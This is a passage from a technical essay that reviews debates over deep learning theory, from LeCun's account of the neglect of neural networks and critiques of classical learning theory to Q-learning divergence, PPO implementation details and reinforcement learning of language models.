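LeCun claimed that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because the networks had no guarantee of convergence. Their training error is not convex, so it can have many separate minima, and nobody could prove that training would find a good one. Rival methods had a convex error, in which any minimum is the best possible. Many of these were kernel methods, which classify a new case by its similarity to stored examples. LeCun called them "glorified template matching", and Rahimi and Recht's prize-winning paper was about speeding them up.

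LeCun told the story at greater length in 2026, in an interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s he had about 7,000 images of handwritten digits from postal codes. Within two months his convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, beat every earlier result on them. By the mid-1990s banks were using the technology to read cheques. Yet the field moved to kernel methods, some of which came from colleagues in his own group, and neural networks were mocked. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS rejected a workshop on deep learning, so LeCun and his allies held an unofficial one that drew hundreds of people. Attitudes changed only after a convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012.

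LeCun is not a neutral witness, but the cheque readers are solid evidence that people neglected a method that worked. His explanation, that researchers preferred provable methods, is less secure, and the interview suggests other causes. AT&T broke up in 1996, which cut his group off from the engineers who sold the cheque readers, and he spent about five years on image compression. Reviewers who rejected one of his papers shortly before the ImageNet result had mostly never heard of convolutional networks, and asked why anyone would learn features that a programmer could write by hand. They were prejudiced against learned features, but they weren't asking for theorems. Researchers also found better ways of training deep networks during those years, and the 2012 winner needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1996. The preference for provable methods probably did slow progress, but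 nobody knows how many of the ten years it accounts for.

Even if LeCun is right about all ten, the fault lay in how researchers chose their methods. A proof that a convex method converges is still true if people gave it too much weight when they allocated jobs and conference slots.

### Hoogland's charge against classical theory

In *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland criticises the theorems themselves. He thinks that classical theorists start from unsuitable assumptions and limits, measure the wrong quantities and aim at the wrong goals. Ngo had already listed statistical learning theory among the abstractions that worsen people's understanding of a subject, along with behaviourism and the old idea that embryos replay the evolution of their species.

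One of the results Hoogland criticises is the universal approximation theorem, which says roughly that a large enough network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded range. He considers it too general because it puts no useful limit on how large the network must be. A lookup table can also approximate any continuous function if it divides the range into small enough cells and stores one value for each. With ten inputs and ten divisions of each, it needs ten billion entries. Since lookup tables and networks share this ability to approximate, it can't explain why networks do better.

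He objects to the usual measures of complexity because they score the whole set of functions a network could compute. Two copies of the same network get the same score, even if one has learned a rule and the other has memorised its examples. He argues that a theory of generalisation has to look at differences between the functions in that set. He also thinks that theorists spend too much effort tightening bounds and too little explaining experimental findings such as double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger.

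Nguyen is less dismissive in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. He accepts that theory often fails to predict when a network will generalise, but thinks even loose bounds help to explain why networks tend to improve with more data. He also credits infinite-width theory with predicting how the best learning rate (the size of the corrections during training) changes as a network grows. Hoogland had dismissed the neural tangent kernel, the best-known theory of infinitely wide networks, but there are other ways to take the width to infinity, and a bad choice of limit doesn't discredit them.

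Hoogland doesn't object to idealisation as such. He wants to build on singular learning theory, which studies how the many settings of a network's weights that compute the same function affect what it learns. Its central theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner in the limit of infinite data, so he too has to justify a limit. One reader replied that any such theory should be judged by whether it predicts non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did worse on this than the tangent kernel.

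Most of the critics' arguments are likewise about particular modelling choices. The cheat-sheet objection counts against tables and against treating unlimited search as a picture of thought. Turner's warning counts against models in which the agent's goal is its reward. Ngo's demand applies to every idealisation, because he asked whoever proposes a model to give a reason, other than its simplicity, to think it useful. This is easy for the lower bound on the lock, which covers every method, but the reason for trusting a claim about what a trained network will do has to include something about the network.

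## The case for idealisations that experiments can test

Ngo wanted trust in an idealised model to rest on something about the network itself, and a measurement can provide that. Researchers who take a third view still idealise, but they choose models whose conclusions can be tested in real networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. Its fourteen authors, most of them at American universities, believe that a mathematical theory of how networks train is already emerging, and they call it learning mechanics.

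### From guarantees to predictions

Classical learning theory mostly proves worst-case guarantees, whereas Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of what typically happens. Their predictions may fail for an atypical network, but their theory is much easier to refute. A guarantee that a network will get at most 60% of new cases wrong is consistent with error rates of both 5% and 50%. But if a theory predicts an error rate of 12% and the network gets 20% wrong, something in the theory is mistaken.

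These idealisations also predict totals and averages, such as the error over a whole data set, rather than the values of individual weights. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

Training also resembles mechanics in that the gradient of the error moves a network through the space of possible weights towards a local minimum of the error, much as forces move an object through space until it settles at a local minimum of potential energy. Physicists had to infer their equations of motion from observations, but engineers wrote the training rule themselves and can record every weight at every step. A researcher in the field, replying in *thoughts on learning mechanics*, finds this encouraging because people knew the fundamental law of deep learning from the start, whereas Newton's second law turned out to be a limiting case of relativity. Simon and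 colleagues think the difficulty is complexity, because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data.

### Deep linear networks

One of their two main solvable models is the deep linear network. In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function, so with *L* layers it computes

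$$f(x)=W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x$$

A product of matrices is another matrix, so this network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. But because its weights multiply one another, the error that training reduces is non-convex, as it is in a real network.

Simon and colleagues credit the classic solution to a 2014 paper by Andrew Saxe and co-authors. The solution assumes infinitely small training steps, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that line up with the patterns in the data. These patterns are the singular vectors of the correlation between inputs and outputs, and the strength of each pattern is its singular value.

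A small case shows how the solution works. Suppose there are two such inputs. The correct first output is 4 times the first input, and the correct second output equals the second input, so the two patterns have strengths 4 and 1. A two-layer network with aligned weights handles each pattern separately, multiplying the input by *a* and then by *b*. It has learned the pattern when *u* = *ab* equals the strength *s*. Training reduces the squared error ½(*s* − *ab*)², so *a* changes at the rate *b*(*s* − *ab*) and *b* at the rate *a*(*s* − *ab*). If *a* and *b* start out equal, they stay equal, and

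$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where *u*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value of *u*. The factor *s* − *u* is what remains to be learned. The factor *u* comes from the second layer, and it slows down any pattern that the network has barely begun to learn. A single layer has no such factor. Its equation is d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*, so it learns the same fraction of both patterns in the same time. Starting from *u*<sub>0</sub> = 0.001, the fractions learned are:

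| Time | Two layers, strong pattern | Two layers, weak pattern | One layer, both patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The deep network thus finishes the strong pattern before it has made much progress on the weak one, although the extra layer doesn't let it compute anything new. According to the formula, a smaller *u*<sub>0</sub> widens the gap. With *u*<sub>0</sub> = 0.001, the network is halfway through the strong pattern at time 1.0 and halfway through the weak one at 3.5. Lowering *u*<sub>0</sub> to a millionth changes those times to 1.9 and 6.9. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights strengthen this ordering in several analyses, as do more layers, noisier training steps and a penalty on large weights.

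Simon and colleagues then point to experiments in which ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The agreement with linear networks is encouraging but loose. In a linear network the strength of a pattern is an exact number, but nonlinear networks have no accepted equivalent, and Simon and colleagues list finding the right measure of complexity as an open problem. Without a measure fixed in advance, an experimenter who sees a network learn A before B can always decide that A was simpler.

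They compare such models to the harmonic oscillator, an idealised mass on a spring. But physicists know that the oscillator applies so widely because almost any system behaves like one when nudged slightly from a stable resting point. There is no comparable argument for deep linear networks. There is one for the neural tangent kernel, the other main solvable model, in certain very wide networks, but that model leaves out the learning of new features.

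### Limits, laws, settings and common behaviour

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence, including solvable models and the usefulness of limits. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it works for the gas in a real container. Many theorists similarly regard a finite network as a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a grid approximates continuous space in a computer simulation. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and say that a general benefit of being finite that nothing else could provide would refute it. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise. Norton's stretched ball is a reason to check it separately for each property of interest, because the ball's surface-to-volume ratio never approaches that of the infinite cylinder.

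They also point to simple laws that researchers found by experiment. The best known are scaling laws, in which the error of a large network falls as a power of its size, its data or its computing budget. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would multiply the error by about 0.79.

A less familiar law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the error around the current weights. When each training step uses the whole training set and a learning rate η, sharpness usually rises and then levels off near 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. This value can be derived by treating the error as a parabola, λ*w*²/2, where λ is the curvature. One step then changes the weight *w* to (1 − ηλ)*w*. When λ exceeds 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A real error surface isn't a perfect parabola, and its other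 terms push the weights back towards regions of lower curvature, so sharpness stays near 2/η and training doesn't diverge.

This result makes a stronger case for learning mechanics than the deep linear network does, because a trivial model predicts a definite number that then appears in experiments on several kinds of network. The conditions are still narrow, however. Engineers normally compute each step from a small random batch of examples, often with methods that adjust the learning rate for each weight, and the theory doesn't yet fully cover either practice. It also doesn't explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

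The fourth line of evidence concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. In the simplest form of training with random batches, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged. Theorists can derive this rule by treating training as a continuous random process. They have also worked out how settings should change with a network's width. Engineers can use the resulting scheme, maximal update parameterisation, to tune a small network and reuse its learning rate in a large one.

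Finally, different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, although recent work finds that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If many systems behave alike, the explanation should involve only what they have in common, so theorists have fewer details to account for.

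The five lines don't carry equal weight. Scaling laws and the resemblance between networks are mostly observations that a theory would have to explain, so they are better evidence that a theory may exist than that anyone has found one.

### Chan's verdict

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar judgement in *Quick Paper Review*, posted in April 2026. He thought Simon and colleagues argued more convincingly that some theory would exist than that it would be broad or useful.

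They had anticipated the objection that researchers have tried for decades to develop a theory without success. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that far more people now work on the theory, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. Chan largely accepted this. They also respond to the complaint that their models are primitive compared with a large language model, arguing that local theories of small pieces can help before anyone can explain the whole. They give as examples scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, ways of tracing a model's outputs to its training data, and new optimisers.

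Chan found the applications weak. In his view, the field has mostly produced more research explaining facts people already knew. He made an exception for rules like maximal update parameterisation, but said that one could find these by trial and error or with simple toy models, and that the engineers he had talked to didn't find academic theories of this kind useful for language models. His evidence about engineers comes from only a few conversations, and he didn't discuss the optimisers. Scaling laws give his view some support, though he didn't make this argument himself. Laboratories can use them to plan training runs because somebody measured them, whether or not anyone can explain them. Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he conceded that parts of the work on infinite width and depth were much more interesting than he had thought.

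His objection about breadth doesn't depend on what engineers use. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer the workings of trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. Chan replied that a theory confined to the physics wouldn't reveal the algorithm that any particular network had learned, and couldn't be used to audit one. Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would therefore fall short of the paper's title. It is more likely to help someone who wants to know how fast a network will learn than someone who wants to know what the network will do with what it has learned.

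### Should theorists study the data instead?

A commenter on the review drew a different lesson from the same record, arguing that theory of the learning process had become impressive but people had learned little from it about the most advanced language models, so the important complexity is probably in the data. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where understanding single neurons helps to show how much of the brain's complexity must lie in their organisation.

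Chan doubted that the failure was so informative. Theory in 2016 was also sophisticated, and it fitted real networks even less well. An experiment from that year had already shown that networks can memorise random labels, so any account of generalisation had to consider what the network was learning, if not the data. He also thought that simple models had achieved more than elaborate ones. His example was work on superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has units. That work led to tools for finding features inside networks, and at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production. He also asked why anyone should expect theory of data to succeed if theory of learning had failed in practice.

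Both of them appealed to no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner has seen some examples with yes-or-no labels and must label the rest. Any rule it uses will get exactly half of them right, on average over every possible labelling of the unseen cases. Learning therefore works only when the data have some structure, as the commenter stressed, but the learner must also favour rules that suit that structure. As Chan put it, a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. The theorems can't settle the argument because they don't show whether the data's structure or the learner's preference for suitable rules is harder to explain.

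Simon and colleagues want a theory of both, but the data side is further behind. The commenter admitted that although writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, nobody has a principled way to work this out from the training errors on the three tasks. *thoughts on learning mechanics* does not describe any existing theory of data as satisfying, but picks out single-index models as the closest. In these, the output depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs, as if a hundred facts about a house affected its price through a single score. A learner that finds the right weights can ignore everything else. According to Simon and colleagues, nonlinear networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods on problems of this type, because they learn which weighted sum matters. Photographs and sentences surely have more structure than a single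 weighted sum can capture.

### Does the phenomenon occur in practice?

A correct prediction can still be irrelevant to anyone who builds a network. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) want researchers to ask whether a surprising phenomenon occurs in real applications before trying to explain it for its own sake. The paper examines three phenomena that have attracted thousands of citations.

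- Double descent, the second fall in error that Hoogland wanted theorists to explain, is no longer expected with suitable regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting). It generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.
- Grokking is a late jump in performance on new data, long after the network has fitted its training data perfectly. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic data sets, and researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by greatly inflating the starting weights.
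- The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could do as well if trained alone. The evidence supports it, but the original way of finding the small network starts by training the large one, which defeats the purpose.

They count the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights to show how easy it can be to produce an explanation. In published examples of both double descent and grokking, the count tracks performance on new data. This doesn't show that primes help networks to generalise, because the researchers fitted the "theory" to these cases afterwards, and it gives no reason to expect anything in other cases.

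Jeffares and van der Schaar would still use such phenomena to test broad theories, as double descent tested the belief that error on new data keeps rising once a model is too complex. They also say that grokking led researchers to find a numerical fault in a standard component of networks and to develop a more stable replacement. These examples make their filter harder to apply, because the benefits were by-products of studying things with little practical relevance. They answer that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one. That seems right as advice about where to spend effort, but it doesn't help determine whether a given explanation is true.

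Scaling laws easily pass this test, but some of the other evidence for learning mechanics does less well. Simon and colleagues count double descent in favour of linearised networks because these networks reproduce it, but this is weak evidence if practitioners hardly ever see double descent.

### Partial theories and independent experiments

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, asks less of theory and more of experiments. He complains that machine learning research has split between chasing benchmark scores and proving theorems about idealised systems, and he lists the 2014 solution of deep linear networks as an example of such a theorem. Simon and colleagues treat the same result as evidence for a testable science. The two descriptions are compatible. The solution is a theorem about linear networks, and it became useful evidence about other networks only when people looked for the same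 ordering in them.

Diaz-Rodriguez wants every idea to come with a signature (a pattern it predicts in a realistic network) and an experiment designed to detect it. For example, theorists proved that in simple classifiers gradient descent keeps moving towards the boundary with the widest margin, the greatest distance from the nearest examples. The signature is that a network's margins should keep growing after it stops making mistakes on its training data. Experimenters found this in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs.

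He thinks that theories are partial and true only in limited circumstances, and that experiments should be able to establish a phenomenon independently of any one theory. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to have limits, but they ultimately want a single account derived from first principles.

Signatures can be too easy to find. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts coarse trends with exceptions, and his example is a hypothetical study of whether language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. The idea comes from an analysis of a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which these models relate words to one another. The signature is a rising similarity between the prompt and the reply, and the control is a simple recurrent network, which has no attention. But a recurrent network might wander off the topic because it is a worse model, and then the contrast would not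 be evidence about attention. A better control would match the language models in ability.

### What each would count as success

Suppose someone fixed a measure of pattern strength in advance and found that a large language model learned strong patterns before weak ones, but that the learning times predicted by the deep linear formula were off by a factor of two. Diaz-Rodriguez would count this as a success, because the signature is the order. Simon and colleagues would probably count it as progress, but they want close quantitative agreement and would have to explain the factor of two. Jeffares and van der Schaar would ask whether practitioners could learn anything from the finding beyond this case, such as how much longer to train for the sake of rare patterns. Chan's standard of usefulness is similar, and he would add that we can't tell from the order of learning what algorithm the model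 ended up with.

A harder test is to predict the exponent of a scaling law before training the networks. Simon and colleagues call this test decisive for any theory of scaling. *thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that this one number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that predicts it correctly has probably identified what matters in each. No theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. Even a correct prediction might not impress an engineer, who can already estimate the exponent by training a few small models.

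## Do convergence proofs for tables hold for neural networks?

Q-learning, the algorithm behind DeepMind's Atari player, has a convergence proof whose conditions can be checked against a real system. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the algorithm learns the correct values for any finite Markov decision process if it keeps its estimates in a table. The Atari player uses a neural network instead, so the proof doesn't cover it. The network might still converge, or it might fail in the way that theorists later warned about.

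### The Q-learning theorem

Suppose the program takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′. It then changes a single entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The square brackets contain the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that the program uses the one reward and next state it observed instead of an average. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards this target. In the problem with states A and B, if the program starts with all entries at zero, uses α = 0.5 and stays in A, it changes the entry for staying from 0 to 0.5.

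Every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The table has a separate entry for every state and action.
- The program tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition. Their sum is infinite, so an entry can move any distance from a bad first guess, and the sum of their squares is finite, so random variation in the rewards averages out. An experience doesn't have to start where the previous one ended, so someone can put the program back in A after it has moved to B.

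Watkins and Dayan prove this with an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the latest card is on top of the deck. To take an action, a player looks down the deck for a card that matches the current state and chosen action, uses it with probability α, and otherwise keeps looking. After using a card, the player receives the reward written on it and moves to the next state it lists, with only the older cards left. The values in the current table are exactly right for this game, and as the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real problem. The proof requires a table because each card must affect only the entry for its own state and action.

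The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes or how much reward is lost along the way. Regret bounds address the lost reward. The correct value of the entry for B is 20, and each visit multiplies the entry's error by 1 − 0.1α. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, an entry that starts at 0 needs more than 10<sup>33</sup> visits to come within 0.01 of 20. A constant step size of 0.1 violates the theorem's conditions, but because the reward in B isn't random, it needs only 757 visits. Practitioners therefore have good reasons to break the conditions even when they use a table.

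An Atari player can't try every action on every screen even once. Watkins also warned in 1989, and again in the 1992 paper, that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

### How shared weights can make values explode

The simplest example of failure has two states, C and D. C leads to D and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. Instead of a table, the program has one weight *w*, and it estimates the value of C as *w* and the value of D as 2*w*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) takes this example from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

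Suppose training updates only the step from C to D. The target for C is γ × 2*w*, so the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(2\gamma w-w)=\left[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\right]w$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08. If *w* starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates, although its correct value is zero.

In a table, the same updates converge. The entry for D stays at 2, and the entry for C approaches 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. These values are wrong only because the updates leave out D, and both entries go to zero once D is updated too. With a shared weight, raising C's value towards its target raises D's value by twice as much, so the target keeps moving away.

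Updating D as well may not be enough. If D leads back to itself, each update of D multiplies *w* by 0.96. With one update of D for each update of C, the combined factor is about 1.037, so *w* still grows without limit. With two, it is about 0.995, so *w* shrinks to zero. A program that learned from its own path through these states would avoid the divergence, because it would spend nearly all its time in D.

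Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the dangerous combination the deadly triad. It consists of function approximation, bootstrapping (using the program's own estimate of the next state's value as part of the target) and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from experience gathered under another). The Atari player has all three. Its learning is off-policy because it learns about the best policy it can find from records of its earlier versions' play.

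According to Plaat, the warning led most researchers to concentrate for some time on linear function approximation, which has better guarantees, and research into the conditions under which deep networks converge came only after the Atari player had succeeded.

### How often Atari networks diverge

van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of the Atari player on 57 games. They used 336 combinations of settings and ran each one three times per game, which makes 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each. Since they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted any run whose estimates went beyond 100 in size as a case of soft divergence.

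The values did not grow without limit in any run. Soft divergence was common, though, and affected 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose past a million and then fell back below 100. The example with C and D can behave the same way if the program also learns a second number *u* and estimates the values as *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*). These estimates seem to diverge at first but then return to zero.

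The experimenters varied each part of the triad. A program can bootstrap less by adding up several observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate. It can learn more off-policy by replaying memories with large errors more often. For plain Q-learning, the share of runs with soft divergence changed as follows:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten observed rewards before an estimate, instead of one | 94% | 21% |
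| Strong preference for memories with large errors, instead of none | 52% | 77% |
| Larger network instead of a small one | 53% | 67% |

The results for bootstrapping and off-policy learning agree with the theory, but the result for network size does not. Larger networks diverged more often under plain Q-learning, although they also played better. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to diverge less, because they thought a larger network would behave more like a table, with an update to one state having less effect on the values of others.

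The theory was also a poor guide to remedies. DeepMind's 2015 version of the Atari player calculated its targets from a separate copy of the network, which the 2018 experiments updated every 10,000 frames. In the example with C and D, such a copy only delays the explosion, because *w* moves towards 1.8 times its old value, the copy is updated to match, and *w* grows again. On Atari, the methods that used the copy for their targets were the most stable. Some methods also corrected for overestimation, which Q-learning produces by taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If two actions are worth 0 and each estimate is randomly +1 or −1, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Correcting for overestimation while using the copy for the targets gave a soft divergence rate of around 10%, compared with 33% when the correction was made without using the copy for the values.

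Runs with impossible values usually played worse. Some played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, apparently because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Value iteration on states A and B likewise found the right action even though every entry was off by more than 14.

The theoretical warning therefore applied only in part to neural networks. Bootstrapping and off-policy learning were sources of instability, as the theory warned, but none of the 57,456 runs showed the unlimited growth seen in the example. The networks still may not have converged to the right values, because an estimate of 90 for a state worth 5 would have passed the test. Longer runs might also have behaved differently.

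The tabular theory has also helped researchers design algorithms. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) approximated a network's update by a linear one and worked out when this update brings any two sets of values closer together, as value iteration does. They used this result to build an algorithm that needs no separate copy of the network. The algorithm performed near or above the best existing methods on standard simulated-robot tasks.

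### Do policy-gradient methods follow the gradient?

Many modern systems choose actions without comparing their values. In a policy-gradient method, the network outputs a probability for each action, and training moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Chi and colleagues note that for a long time little was known about whether such methods reach the best policy, because the expected reward can have many peaks. The recent convergence proofs depend on special structure in the problem.

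Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested a more basic assumption, that the algorithms follow the gradient at all. They studied two popular methods, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on simulated robots. Standard implementations estimate the gradient from about 2,000 pairs of state and action. They calculated a far more accurate gradient from ten million pairs and compared gradient directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

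The usual estimates were poor, especially on a humanoid robot and late in training, and the cosine was sometimes zero or negative. The robots still kept improving. This is plausible because a small step with a cosine of 0.1 gains about a tenth as much as an equally long step in the steepest direction, and training takes many steps. But a theory that assumes good estimates can't be used to predict how much progress to expect when they are poor.

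Both methods also train a value network, which predicts future reward so that the program can judge whether an action did better than expected. On a walking robot, this network fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were off from the true values by about 50%. Even so, programs trained without any such baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Other results are harder to explain as noise. TRPO and PPO maximise a substitute for the reward, calculated from recent data, which should rise and fall with the real reward near the current policy. It did early in training, but later, steps that raised the substitute often lowered the real reward. With far more data, this problem mostly disappeared for TRPO, but PPO's steps still pointed towards lower reward.

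### How much of PPO is in the details?

The substitute objective is reliable only near the current policy, so TRPO limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. PPO replaces this limit with a simpler method called clipping. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out does not increase the objective further.

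*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why clipping can't enforce the range. The ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, and a large enough first step can move the ratio far outside the range. In their experiments, the largest ratios exceeded the limit, although the average change in the policy stayed small.

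They also found nine details in the standard PPO code that its paper barely mentions or leaves out. The program rescales rewards, standardises observations, lowers the learning rate during training and chooses its starting weights in a particular way, for example. To separate the effect of these details from that of the algorithm, the researchers ran PPO without them and TRPO with similar ones, training at least 80 programs for each average:

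| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on the walker, but without the details it doesn't beat TRPO there. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details matter more than the choice between the algorithms. This seems right for the walker and the hopper. On the humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO by 224 points, so the choice of algorithm mattered there too, though the older one did better. The comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but gave PPO the standard set. Clipping may also help on the walker, where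 PPO scores 425 points less without it.

PPO's designers started from a theorem about small policy changes, but much of the improvement came from parts of the code that the theorem doesn't cover. A high score for PPO is therefore weak evidence for the reasoning behind clipping.

### The decision problem behind the benchmark

Implementation details also determine which problem the program solves. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, criticises researchers for defining their algorithms for Markov decision processes and testing them on Atari without saying how the two correspond.

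A single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so it is an incomplete state, though it is the natural choice. Programs usually see four frames at once and repeat each action for four frames, and Castro found that changing either number can greatly affect the score. That shouldn't happen if a single screen were a complete state. Mnih and colleagues define the state as the whole history, which solves the problem in theory but not in practice.

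The training rewards also differ from the points used for scoring. Clipping makes a reward of 1,000 equal to a reward of 1. The program also learns with a discount factor, but researchers score it by adding up undiscounted points. With a discount factor of 0.99, one point now is worth more than 100 points that arrive one per step starting 500 steps later, because the discounted value of those 100 points is only about 0.42. Even a perfect solution to the training problem can therefore get a low score.

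Software libraries also define the problem differently. Losing a life ends the episode by default in the popular libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3, but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. This setting alone had a large effect on scores. When Castro compared the Atari player with Rainbow, a later and more elaborate version, the ranking depended on which games he included.

All this makes it harder to test theory on Atari. If a tabular method's prediction fails there, the cause may be the network, the missing information about the state or the difference between the training reward and the score. This problem mostly doesn't affect the 2018 divergence study, because its limit of 100 follows from the clipped rewards that the programs received.

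### Reinforcement learning of language models

Training language models with reinforcement learning now provides a very different test. In the simplest version, the model answers a question and receives a reward of 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). This fits the formalism better than Atari in one respect, because the model receives the whole state as input, and the state and action together determine the next state.

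*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes learning action values directly in the weights of a language model as unstable and prone to divergence. It avoids this by learning how far each value improves on a fixed baseline. This is a practical observation rather than a count of failures like the Atari study, but it suggests that divergence is still a risk in much larger networks.

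Many researchers avoid the danger by not bootstrapping. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek made popular, does without the value network, or critic, that PPO uses to evaluate individual steps. It samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average.

Clipping still has little effect in some setups. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that PPO becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method if it takes only one step on each batch of data. In the paper's experiments, a method that took one step per batch was more stable than versions of PPO that took several.

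The theorem about small policy changes is less useful as stated. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the classical bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). This factor is infinite here because language-model training normally doesn't discount rewards. The paper derives a replacement in which the length of the answer plays a similar role. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that classical bounds on the substitute's error grow with the square of the length. If such a bound were 0.01 for an answer of 100 tokens, it would be 100 for one of 10,000 tokens, which is vacuous when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

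The same paper derives tighter bounds, some of which grow only in proportion to length, but they depend on the largest change at any single token. Clipping can't control that change, and Engstrom and colleagues found much the same with robots. The proposed algorithm therefore discards whole answers that break the limit. In addition, the software that generates answers often assigns slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, which makes training off-policy even when its designers didn't intend it to be.

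Theorists have had more success working out which direction GRPO follows. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a single question, GRPO's average update is the ideal gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the model answers correctly. The proof assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers and that the policy has barely changed since it produced them.

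The factor matters when a model trains on many questions, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In a large group with a success rate of *p*, the standard deviation is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.1 for one it gets right 99% of the time. The easier question gets about five times the weight it should relative to the harder one. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO makes models overconfident about random outcomes, and notes that without the division, the estimate is proportional to an unbiased one.

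An average can point the right way while individual estimates are mostly noise, as Ilyas and colleagues had found. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, follow up that work with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. For a batch of *B* complete attempts at a task, they predict

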